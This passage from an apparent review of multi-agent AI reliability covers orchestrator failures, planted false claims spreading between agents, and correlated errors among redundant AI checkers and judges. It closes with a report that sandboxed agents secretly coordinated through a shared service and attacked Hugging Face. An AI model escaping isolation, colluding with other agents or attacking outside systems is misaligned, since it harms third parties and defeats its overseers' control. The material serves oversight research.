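They also ran an experiment with six agents on grok-4.3, a model from xAI. They planted a false answer in one agent and varied how many links each agent had to others. The false answer spread to an average of 0.67 neighbors when each agent had two links, 1.33 with four and 1.67 with five. When they let the error run its full course on a smaller set of tasks, it reached 20% of the other agents when each agent had two links and 33% with four or five.

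This supports the model less than it first appears to. Each agent had a private source labeled with a reliability between 74% and 90%, while a false report from a neighbor was always labeled 80%. In all 420 decisions, the agents followed the source with the higher number and answered "unsure" when the two were equal. Two of the six private sources were rated below 80%, so one third of exposed agents adopted the error, and the results are one third of the two, four and five agents exposed. The experiment confirms that more links expose more agents, but it does not show how agents react to false claims that come without a reliability rating.

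The accuracy condition also assumes that agents make independent mistakes. If they tend to make the same mistakes because they run on similar models, extra links improve accuracy less than the formula predicts but spread false claims just as easily. Fewer networks then meet both conditions, and there may be none that do.

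## Studies that trace failures to the orchestrator

When Xie and colleagues planted a false notice in an orchestrator, the notice reached every agent in the team. Orchestrators also make mistakes of their own, and several research groups have tried to count how many of a team's failures start with the orchestrator. Their counts depend a good deal on how they assign blame.

### Why a central agent can fail for everyone

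The orchestrator of a centralized team writes the plan, assigns each part to a worker, and decides when the work is done. It is also the only agent that sees the whole task. Reid and colleagues point out that it can harm the whole team by splitting a task badly, picking the wrong specialists, or performing worse as a job becomes more complex.

Suppose the bicycle maker asks whether it should start selling to employers, who would lease electric bicycles to their staff. The orchestrator treats this as a request for a general market report and assigns the usual five sections, all about sales to consumers. The market-size and pricing workers correctly report how many bicycles consumers bought last year and what they paid. The regulation worker summarizes consumer law and leaves out the tax rules for leased bicycles, which its instructions did not mention. The forecast follows from the sales figures.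 The orchestrator compares each section with the instructions it wrote, finds that all five comply, and declares the report finished.

Every worker did its job, but the report still does not answer the question. The workers could not have noticed the mistake because none of them saw the maker's request. Assigning each section to two workers would not have helped, because both would have been answering the wrong question. A checker would need the original request to catch the mistake, which is one argument for a supervisor separate from the orchestrator.

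A central step can also fail because of a simple formatting error. AgentVerse, a framework for agent teams, begins by having a language model recruit a set number of agents and list them in a fixed format. *MASLab* (2025), a codebase for comparing such frameworks, analyzes AgentVerse's errors with a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B. Format errors, notably in the recruiting step, caused 57% of the failures on a set of math problems and 53% on a test of general knowledge. The model may have been able to solve many of those problems, but the team never reached a final answer. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes.

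### Fourteen types of failure

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) provides the most widely used classification of team failures. Six expert annotators read traces from real runs, described what went wrong without a preset list of categories, and grouped their descriptions into 14 types. The researchers based the final list on 150 traces, then used a language model, OpenAI's o1, to apply it to a collection of more than 1,600.

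The annotators measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 0 means that two annotators agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means that they always agree. The human annotators scored 0.24 in their first round, then rewrote the definitions together and averaged 0.88 on new traces. The o1 annotator matched the human labels 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. These figures imply that about 74% agreement would have happened by chance, since most types of failure are absent from most traces.

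| Group | Types and their shares of all labeled failures |
|---|---|
| System design (about 44%) | Repeating steps 15.7%; not knowing when to stop 12.4%; disobeying the task 11.8%; losing the conversation history 2.8%; disobeying the assigned role 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (about 32%) | Acting against one's own reasoning 13.2%; drifting off the task 7.4%; failing to ask for clarification 6.8%; restarting the conversation 2.2%; ignoring another agent's input 1.9%; withholding information 0.85% |
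| Checking the result (about 24%) | Checking incorrectly 9.1%; checking too little or not at all 8.2%; stopping too early 6.2% |

The exact shares depend on which traces the collection includes. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes shares of 42%, 37% and 21% for the three groups, from an earlier version of the collection.

These categories describe what went wrong, not which agent was responsible. Repeated steps, not knowing when to stop and stopping too early add up to about 34%, and all three involve keeping track of what the team has done and still has to do, which is the orchestrator's job in a centralized team. But not all seven frameworks in the collection (ChatDev, MetaGPT, HyperAgent, AppWorld, AG2, Magentic-One and OpenManus) have a central agent. In MetaGPT, for example, agents read from and write to a common pool of messages. The classification therefore supports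 the view that coordination often fails, but it doesn't show how often an orchestrator causes the failure.

A failure label also doesn't prove that the behavior affected the outcome. Cemri and colleagues found some of the same behaviors in runs that succeeded. For example, an agent that repeats a step may waste a few tokens and still finish correctly.

The researchers tried to improve two of the teams without changing the model. For ChatDev, which imitates a software company, they first wrote clearer role descriptions. In a second version, they changed the structure so that work continued until the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that the program had passed its reviews. On one set of 32 programming tasks, ChatDev originally solved 8 (25.0%), compared with 11 (34.4%) with the better prompts and 13 (40.6%) with the new structure. These gains are small enough to be due to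 chance. On another set of programming problems, where ChatDev's success rate was already 89.6%, the new structure added only about two points. For AG2, a better prompt raised GPT-4's score on math problems from about 85% to 90%, while a new structure barely helped.

The more successful version of ChatDev let one agent decide when the work was done. This change made the team more reliable but also more dependent on a single agent.

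The models in this collection belong to the GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families, which newer models have long surpassed. Some types of failure, such as losing the conversation history, may be much rarer now. Others, such as failing to ask for clarification, could persist because they depend on what the agents have been told about the task and one another.

### Who gets the blame

In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) blame the orchestrator more directly. They built four centralized teams with GPT-4o as orchestrator and workers running on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. One team did long research tasks, one wrote code, one operated a web browser, and one answered questions by looking up documents. They read the failed runs and classified each as an orchestrator failure (an error in planning or in choosing a worker) or a worker failure (an error in using tools).

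The orchestrator was responsible for 67.7% of failures on average. Its share was highest, at 79.0%, in the team that looked up documents, where it often failed to reconcile conflicting reports from its workers. It was lowest, at 63.8%, in the browser team, whose workers struggled with invalid image addresses and unexpected page content. If the average weights each team equally, the other two teams were both at about 64%.

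The orchestrator's share of the blame should be compared with its share of the team's work, which is also large. Zhu and colleagues print one complete run from a later experiment, in which a team answers a question about a company's sales in Europe. Over five rounds, the orchestrator plans five times and reviews the results five times, while the workers take six turns between them, so the orchestrator takes 10 of the 16 turns, or 62.5%. If the fatal mistake were equally likely to occur in any turn, the orchestrator would get about 63% of the blame, almost exactly its share in three of the four teams. The comparison is rough, since a worker may make several tool calls in one turn and the earlier teams may have worked differently. Still, a share of 64% does not show that orchestrators are worse at their jobs than workers are at theirs, only that an extra check on the orchestrator might prevent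 the most failures.

The two categories also lead to some ambiguous cases being attributed to the orchestrator. For example, a worker might misread a document, and the orchestrator might then miss the mistake and plan the next step badly. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge a related problem. An orchestrator can change the plan to compensate for a worker's mistake, but this adds to its load and makes it more likely to fail later, which they say partly explains its higher apparent failure rate. They do not report in their appendix how many people labeled the runs or how often the labelers agreed.

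The effect of the rule can be large. Suppose the orchestrator writes a fatally bad plan in 20% of tasks, each of five workers independently makes a fatal error in 5%, and nobody catches anything. The team then fails in

1 − 0.80 × 0.95^5 ≈ 38% of tasks.

The share of failures attributed to the orchestrator depends on the investigator's rule for assigning blame, even when the agents behave identically. An investigator who blames the earliest fatal error attributes 20/38 of failures, or about 53%, to the orchestrator, because the plan always comes first. The share falls to about 41% if the investigator blames a worker whenever a worker made a fatal error. It rises to 100% if the investigator holds the orchestrator responsible for every mistake it failed to catch.

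Chance makes attribution harder still. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *InconLens* that the same agent can succeed in one run and fail in another with identical inputs. Suppose a team fails 60% of the time with a poor plan and 30% of the time with a good one. Someone who reads only the failed runs with the poor plan might blame the plan for all of them, although about half would probably have failed anyway. To separate the plan's effect from chance, an investigator would have to run the team many times with each plan.

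Automated methods do not yet reliably identify which agent caused a failure, or at which step. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 agent teams and had people mark the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best automated method for each task matched the human choice of agent 53.5% of the time and the choice of step 14.2% of the time. Some methods did worse than random guessing. The tests included o1 and DeepSeek R1, and later models may well do better. In 2026, however, Yan and colleagues still considered human developers indispensable for finding root causes.

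There may also be no single agent responsible for a failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a classification that allows several labels for one failure, because several causes can interact. For the bicycle report, an investigator could reasonably label the bad split, the instructions that left out the original request, and the final check that compared the sections only with the plan.

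### Measuring an orchestrator's indecision

Zhu and colleagues also wanted to explain why orchestrators fail. At each step, their orchestrator had to choose among seven workers. They measured how undecided it was with entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of choosing worker i. If the orchestrator is certain to choose one worker, H is 0. If it is evenly split between two, H is 1, and if all seven are equally likely, H is log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81.

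Across all the tested models combined, one worker received 67.7% of the first assignments and another received 30.0%. By the sixth step, the most frequently chosen worker received only 21.6%. The researchers interpret this as growing uncertainty. But most tasks may begin in much the same way, by reading the input, and then require different workers, so orchestrators that always chose correctly could produce the same pattern.

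They then fitted a curve to the entropy over time:

H(t) = A e^(−γt) sin(ωt + φ) + β ln(t + 1) + H₀.

The first term represents an orchestrator that tries different workers and gradually settles. The second grows slowly and represents the burden of a longer history. The curve fits well, but it has six adjustable numbers and the main analysis covers only six steps, so the fit is weak evidence for the theory. A test over 12 steps is somewhat more informative. Steps with higher entropy had lower success, with a correlation of −0.73, but this may be only because both change as a task goes on.

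One test in the study replaced the workers' outputs with clean, correct evidence and left the orchestrator's job otherwise the same. The size of the initial swings, A, fell from 3.16 to 0.49, and the sensitivity to history, β, fell from 0.47 to 0.16. Adding noise to the outputs instead raised A to 9.85. Much of an orchestrator's apparent indecision therefore comes from the outputs it receives from the workers.

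The choice of orchestrator still mattered. In the main experiment, Zhu and colleagues kept the same workers and changed only the orchestrator's model. They used 679 tasks with several checkpoints each, and counted a task as a success only if the team passed every checkpoint. Teams succeeded on 44% of tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the orchestrator, 29% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 12% with GPT-5 and 7% with DeepSeek-R1.

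Zhu and colleagues attribute GPT-5's surprisingly low score to too much reasoning. An orchestrator has to read the request, its instructions and long reports from workers, and they argue that a model's own reasoning crowds these out. When they set GPT-5 to reason less, it used about 69% fewer tokens and passed 30.2% of the individual checkpoints instead of 25.1%, a modest gain. Strict checkpoints may penalize a model that has the right fact but words it differently, so the ranking is more reliable as evidence that orchestrators differ than as a guide to choosing one.

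The orchestrator's instructions contain another weakness. The same model reviews and plans in separate modes. It condenses each worker's output into a short summary when reviewing, and receives only that summary when planning. Under the planning instructions, it must also treat intermediate results as true unless there is a clear sign of error. This saves tokens and avoids endless rechecking, but if the review misses a mistake, the planner has little reason or opportunity to find it.

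### Unclear instructions and misrouted tasks

In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted several mistakes that an orchestrator might make, so they knew where each fault began. They first tested routing, the choice of how to handle a task. A router could send each task to a tool, run code, split the task into parts, or answer by reasoning alone.

The test had 26 cases. In 16 of them, simple labels attached to the task pointed to the right choice, and in the other 10 the labels were missing or misleading. A router that followed keywords and labels, without reading what the task was about, got all 16 right and all 10 wrong. Its failure on the 10 cases was expected, because the researchers wrote them to mislead a router that relies on labels. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read the task description, got all 26 right. The more useful result is that a simple program that compared words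 in the description, without a language model, also got all 10 difficult cases right.

Chen and colleagues warn that a misrouted task can still produce a plausible answer, so nobody notices the failure. They offer this as motivation for their work and did not measure how plausible such answers look. In a smaller test on 20 arithmetic problems, an agent told to split each problem into steps and an agent told to solve it in one go both got every answer right, but the second recovered only 37% of the intermediate results that a good split would have produced. A reviewer could not have told the two agents apart from their final answers, and would have had much less to check in the second agent's work.

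The next test followed errors through a chain of calculations in which each stage used the previous result. A single Claude agent worked through all the stages, with faults planted in its prompts, so the test only loosely imitates a team. There were 30 runs for each fault.

| Planted fault | Correct final result | Later stages spoiled, on average |
|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 100% | 0 |
| The instruction is ambiguous | 30% | 1.4 |
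| The history contains a wrong value | 0% | 2.0 |
| Other agents' outputs conflict | 0% | 2.0 |
| The agent acts too early | 0% | 2.0 |

When the tool failed, the agent did the calculation itself. When the instruction was ambiguous, it guessed the intended operation about a third of the time. The last three faults spoiled every later stage, so they spoiled more stages in longer chains. In a chain of seven stages, all faults except the tool failure spoiled an average of 4.7 later stages. Much of this follows from arithmetic, since a calculation that starts from a wrong number will nearly always end with one. A real team might have a stage that does not depend on the wrong value, or one that checks it against an outside source.

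The ambiguous instruction is the closest of the five to a poor brief from an orchestrator, and a stronger model did not handle it better. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered in 10% of runs, the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 20%, and Sonnet 4.6 in 33% when the researchers repeated the test. With 30 runs each, these differences may be chance, but the results don't suggest that a more capable worker can reliably guess what an orchestrator forgot to tell it. Sonnet recovered in 40% of runs when the researchers described the same calculation as a loan application, perhaps because the business setting gave it some hints.

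Retrying did not repair the hidden faults, because the fault was still in the prompt and the agent repeated the error. When Chen and colleagues gave a model the correct value from the previous stage and let it fix what looked wrong, it recovered from 67% of hidden faults. Without the correct value it recovered from 8%, about the same as with no repair. An orchestrator asked to check its own team usually lacks the correct value too, since most of its information about the work comes from the workers.

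### Strong workers or a strong orchestrator

In mixed-model tests by Kim and colleagues, teams did slightly better with three strong workers and a weak orchestrator than with three weak workers and a strong orchestrator. This seems to conflict with studies that trace failures to the orchestrator. Part of the conflict disappears because Zhu and colleagues counted where failures occurred, while Kim and colleagues measured how much a stronger model helped. An orchestrator could cause most of a team's failures and still improve little with a stronger model, if those failures come from missing information or from an output format the model handles badly.

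The teams also had different jobs. Zhu and colleagues' orchestrator had to choose among seven specialists, and a wrong choice could leave a worker without the tool it needed. In Kim and colleagues' web research, every worker had the same tools, so it mattered less which one received a given search. The orchestrator probably matters more in a team of specialists.

Most importantly, the quality of the workers affects how well the orchestrator performs. In Zhu and colleagues' test with clean evidence, better outputs from the workers made the same orchestrator much more decisive. Stronger workers may therefore prevent failures that an annotator would have attributed to the orchestrator, so both findings could be true of the same team.

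An experiment could settle this by repairing each part separately. Researchers could rerun each of 100 failed tasks several times, first with a correct plan written by a person and the original workers, then with the original orchestrator and correct outputs from the workers. If the correct plan fixed 60 tasks and the correct outputs fixed 55, with 30 tasks in both groups, then 30 failures needed a better plan, 25 needed better work, and either repair would have fixed another 30. The remaining 15 needed both repairs or something else. Whether the orchestrator or the workers appeared to cause most of the failures would depend on which of them was blamed for the shared 30. Zhu and colleagues have run a version of the second repair, but they report its effect on the entropy curve, not on how many tasks succeeded.

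## Whether redundant checkers make the same mistakes

An orchestrator that also checks the work is likely to miss its own mistakes. The obvious remedy is to add a second checker, but how much that helps depends mostly on whether it misses the same errors as the first.

### What a second checker adds

In the earlier example, five workers each made a serious error 10% of the time and one checker missed 20% of errors, so about 10% of reports went out spoiled. Suppose the developer adds another checker that also misses 20%, and either of them can send work back. If their misses are independent, an error gets past both with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the chance of a spoiled report falls to

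1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.04)^5 ≈ 0.02.

Now suppose that half of each checker's misses have a shared cause, such as a kind of chart that both misread. Both checkers always miss these errors, which make up 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of all errors. By chance, they also both miss about 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of errors. Together, the checkers therefore miss about 11% of errors, and about 5% of reports go out spoiled.

Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model. If each checker misses a share q of errors, and a share β of those misses comes from a cause that defeats every checker at once, then

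joint miss rate ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)².

| β | Errors that both checkers miss | Spoiled reports, two checkers | Spoiled reports, three checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 5.2% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| 0.25 | 7.3% | 3.6% | 2.6% |
| 0.5 | 11.0% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 9.6% | 9.6% |

The joint miss rate cannot fall below βq, however many checkers the developer adds. A third checker cuts the number of spoiled reports to a fifth if the checkers are independent, but barely changes it if β is 0.5. The model is crude, since a real shared cause might defeat only two of three checkers, and finding β takes an experiment.

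### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers argued about the same problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several programmers separately write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. Claims that this would make software very reliable depended on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

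Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification, and told them not to discuss it. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. It evaluated 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle, and produced 241 yes-or-no results. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests, which differed between versions so that the testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million further inputs and counted a failure whenever any of the 241 results differed from those of a carefully tested reference program.

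The versions were individually very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. To predict how often they would fail together, let pᵢ be the failure rate of version i. If failures are independent, the chance that no version fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇).

The chance that two or more versions fail on the same input is 1 minus P₀, the chance that none fails, minus the chance that exactly one fails. Assuming independent failures, Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that this should happen on 127 of the million inputs. Knight and Leveson observed it on 1,255, about 100 standard deviations more than expected. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

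About half of the 45 faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. In one case, a program had to use the angle formed by three points to decide whether they lie on a straight line. They do if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. The shared faults occurred across both universities, so common teaching does not easily explain them. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are simply harder, so people who have never met make mistakes in the same places.

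### The dispute over what it implied

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment had used casual methods and classroom programmers. They conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

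Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that it is wrong to count only identical faults, because two programs can fail on the same input through different faults, and a vote goes wrong either way. The UCLA group had published neither failure rates nor a test of independence for its six programs. A NASA-led study with 20 programs from four universities had tested independence and also rejected it.

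Testing may leave shared faults behind. In the UCLA experiment, testing and inspection after acceptance found 11 more faults, which also included one identical pair, a much higher proportion than among the first 82. The numbers are tiny, but a test author may well overlook the same awkward case as the programmer, and Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures.

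Knight and Leveson concluded only that failures were not independent for their problem, and that reliability calculated as if they were would be too optimistic. They did not conclude that N-version programming was useless. For the most critical systems, it may be impossible to do better than guess whether failures are independent. American aviation rules require some failures to be rarer than about one in a billion hours of flight, and observing a billion hours would take one machine over 100,000 years. Butler and Finelli therefore argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level.

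### The same test with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents. They combined five agent products with 23 models and asked each for a version in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million inputs. If the versions had failed independently, about 115 inputs would have caused two or more to fail together, but 429 did.

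The excess is smaller than in 1986, but the pattern is more worrying for anyone hoping that programs from different products will fail independently. Ron and colleagues compared programs in pairs, leaving out those that never failed. They found that 65% of pairs from the same agent product failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 55% of pairs from different products. In each of the three programming languages, 419 inputs made at least two programs fail, and these were apparently the same inputs in all three.

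Most of the shared failures came from one geometric calculation. The specification requires checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which means finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger. They took the same tempting shortcut even though the specification was unambiguous on this point.

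### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Checking is more like answering a question than writing a program, and researchers have measured overlapping errors much more widely on questions than on programs. They cannot measure this overlap just by counting how often two models agree, because two good models agree mostly by being right.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that compared team architectures, compared pairs of models only on questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models on Helm, a public leaderboard run at Stanford, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if each had picked at random among three wrong options. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

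Agreement above the level expected from random picking does not prove that the models share a peculiar way of thinking, because some wrong options seem more plausible than others to people and models alike. The cause hardly matters for oversight, because an error gets through whenever both checkers miss it.

Kim, Garg and colleagues then looked for factors that make two models' errors similar. On the Hugging Face data, a shared developer raised agreement on errors by about 7 percentage points, and a shared architecture by about 8. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2 points. More accurate models agreed more on their errors even after the researchers allowed for these factors. One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. A customer who bought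 one to check the other would have had hardly any redundancy and no easy way to know that.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure, κₚ, that covers all questions. It works like Cohen's kappa, except that the agreement expected by chance is calculated from the two models' accuracy.

Two models that are each right 90% of the time on questions with four options would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 / 3 ≈ 81% of questions if they erred independently and picked wrong options at random. If they actually agree on 87%, κₚ is about 0.3. Goel and colleagues calculate agreement from the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as similar.

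The researchers next tested whether judges, language models that grade other models' output, favor answers from models like themselves. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, compared with 67% for Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% compared with 41%).

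Goel and colleagues also compared each of 130 models of varying ability with similarly accurate models from other developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. This matches what Kim, Garg and colleagues found, but both studies draw on the Hugging Face leaderboard, so they are not fully independent. Both also use multiple-choice questions and models that newer ones have since surpassed, and neither shows that capability causes the similarity. If the trend continues, checkers' remaining mistakes will overlap most when people rely on checkers for work that people can no longer easily check.

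### Nine judges, about two votes

Work from 2026 turns these correlations into a more practical number, the number of independent judges that a panel is worth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, the effective number of judges is

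n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The nine judges' errors had a correlation (φ) of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to only about 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.391 ≈ 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected under independence.

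A correlation of this size is close to the one assumed in the two-checker example. For two checkers that each miss 20% of errors, the joint miss rate is 0.2² + φ × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 10% if φ is 0.39. At that rate, 5% of the bicycle reports would still go out spoiled. Kohli's judges classified sentences rather than checking agents' work, so the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that a β of 0.5 is not too pessimistic.

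Kohli's changes to the setup did little to make the judges more independent. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the options and adding randomness left n between 2.15 and 2.18, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Judges from the same developer were only slightly more correlated than others. The three most similar pairs each combined judges from different developers, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the most similar. The whole panel scored 72.0%, about the same as its best judge at 71.8%, and it did clearly worse than the best judge on two similar sets of questions.

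Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and a panel that contradicts a narrow human majority is not always wrong. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes. Kohli estimates that panels of human annotators are worth 4.0 to 5.8. That comparison slightly favors people, because the human majority also defines the right answer.

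*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found somewhat more independence, with ten judges worth 3.5 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in the random seed of their training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, while different models averaged 0.24. In the two-checker formula, this difference cuts the joint miss rate from about 10% to 8%. Choosing different models therefore helps, but far less than it would if their errors were independent.

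### Agreement reached through discussion

The judges in these studies voted separately. When agents discuss a question first, they can lose whatever independence they had at the start.

Suppose five agents must choose between two answers, and each is independently right 60% of the time. The majority is right 68% of the time. The agents are unanimous in only 9% of cases, but their unanimous answers are right 88% of the time. If the agents talk first and the minority always gives in, the group is still right 68% of the time, but it is now unanimous in every case. A person can then no longer use unanimity to tell which answers are more likely to be right.

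Real discussions can do better than this if an agent with the right answer can demonstrate it, for example with a calculation that the others can repeat. They can do worse if a confident agent with the wrong answer persuades a correct majority. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025), a conceptual paper without experiments, argues that training often rewards a model more for agreeing than for disagreeing, which is one reason to expect agents to yield too easily.

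VentureBeat's *AI teams agreed on the wrong answer in 75% of debates* (2026) reports that Outshift, a unit of Cisco, staged debates among teams of five agents, and that in 75% of them all five agreed on the wrong outcome. The agents backed off their positions, which also kept token use low, so a report on costs would have made these debates look efficient. The article is a weak source, because Outshift sponsored it and offers tools for the problem. It also does not give the number of debates, the questions, the models, or how many agents were right at the start. Without the starting answers, readers cannot tell whether discussion led agents to abandon right answers or only failed to correct wrong ones. The mechanism is plausible, and Xie and colleagues' experiments showed how repetition spreads a claim through a team, but the 75% should not be taken as a general rate.

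A simple precaution is to have the software record each checker's verdict before showing it the others' verdicts. The record then preserves any early disagreement, even if the checkers come to agree during discussion.

### What two checkers can stop sharing

Most developers who want diverse checkers start by using different models. The evidence above suggests that this reduces the overlap in the checkers' mistakes but leaves most of it. It also doesn't fix errors in what the checkers read. If both see only a worker's summary of an outdated web page, a checker from another company will approve an outdated figure just as readily.

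Giving checkers separate sources of information deals with this kind of error directly. Nuclear plants commonly have parallel protection channels of different designs. Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky describe in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity* how each channel takes in plant data separately and can shut the reactor down without the others. In the bicycle team, one checker could read the report while another looked up the main figures at the statistics office without seeing the workers' sources. The second check takes more work because it repeats some of the research, but that repetition makes it useful.

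It is hard to make checkers' instructions independent of each other. Kohli's rewordings changed nothing, presumably because the judges were still answering the same question. Knight and Leveson made a similar complaint about an N-version experiment with specifications in three languages. One person had written all three, so any misunderstanding could pass into each. Giving the checkers different jobs is more promising. One could compare each figure with its source, while another compares the report with the customer's original request to look for a bad plan.

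Shared tools can also make checkers fail together. Knight and Leveson gave all their programmers the same function for comparing numbers, so that rounding differences would not look like errors. Four of the programmers used it to compare the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they sometimes gave different results with the function's limited precision. Two checkers that rely on the same search engine or database face the same risk.

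The largest step toward independence is to use a checker that is not a language model. A short program can confirm that regional sales add up to the national total, and fluent writing does not affect its result. Goel and colleagues recommend adding formal checks, such as tests of whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. Such checks cover only what someone has specified exactly, so a program that verifies the sum cannot detect that a forecast rests on a silly assumption. They also lose much of their independence if the model that wrote the work also writes the tests, since it may repeat its misunderstanding in both, as Ron and colleagues' agents probably would have done by writing tests for the wrong circle.

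The protection a second checker adds also depends on who can act on its verdict. Bisconti and colleagues ask that supervisors have separate authority, use different signals and observe the agents through different routes. If the orchestrator decides whether to pass on the second checker's objection, the second checker adds little protection against the orchestrator.

### Why an imperfect second checker still helps

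Redundancy can still greatly reduce failures when checkers share some mistakes. In Knight and Leveson's data, single versions failed on about 0.07% of inputs on average, and majority votes of three versions failed on about 0.004%. Voting therefore cut failures roughly 18-fold, compared with the more than 600-fold cut that the versions' failure rates imply if they had failed independently. Hatton (1997), in *Are N average software versions better than 1 good version?*, reanalyzed the same data and concluded that several average versions may well be more reliable than one good one.

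Ron and colleagues report a smaller gain from voting among their agents' programs. On average, single programs failed on 387 inputs and majorities of three failed on 131. One program failed on 10,469 inputs. Without it, the single-program average would be about 173, so voting helped mainly by outvoting a program whose errors the others did not share. Voting could not correct the shared mistake about circles. None of the admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex ever failed, so a developer who happened to choose Codex would have needed no vote. As with Kohli's best judge, though, it is hard to know beforehand which one to choose.

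Redundant checkers can also raise an alarm when they disagree, instead of voting. Knight and Leveson describe the flap controls of the Airbus A310, which ran two separately written programs and disconnected if the programs' outputs stayed too far apart, leaving the crew with backup procedures. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed. This arrangement needs a safe state to fall back on, and it misses cases where both programs make the same error.

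In Kohli's data, disagreement among judges could reveal most of the panel's errors, even though the judges were heavily correlated. The panel's majority was wrong on about 280 of 1,000 items, and the judges had disagreed on roughly 250 of those. If people had reviewed every item with a disagreement and corrected the errors, only about 29 would have remained. They would have had to review 681 items, but the set was chosen partly for its difficulty, and the burden should be lighter on easier work.

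A second checker that can reject work on its own also adds false alarms. If each checker independently rejects 5% of sound reports, the pair rejects nearly 10% of them. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that redundancy can even cause accidents. The developer could instead spend the same money on improving the first checker. Cutting its misses from 20% to 10% would reduce spoiled reports to about 5%, as much as adding a second checker that shares half of the first one's misses. Knight and Leveson similarly pointed out that supporters of N-version programming had seldom compared it with spending the money on better testing or formal verification.

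## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026: agents assumed to be separate

In July 2026, OpenAI relied on software to keep tens of thousands of agents apart while it tested their hacking skills, much as Knight and Leveson relied on telling their student programmers not to discuss the work. About 1,200 of the agents made contact anyway, through an internal service they all used. Between July 8 and July 13 they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not meant these agents to be a team, and they had no orchestrator, common task or permitted links.

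Two detailed accounts appeared on August 26. One is a technical report by OpenAI, and the other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Greenblatt is from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

### Separate runs, one shared service

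The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI gave every agent its own sealed computing environment and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities.

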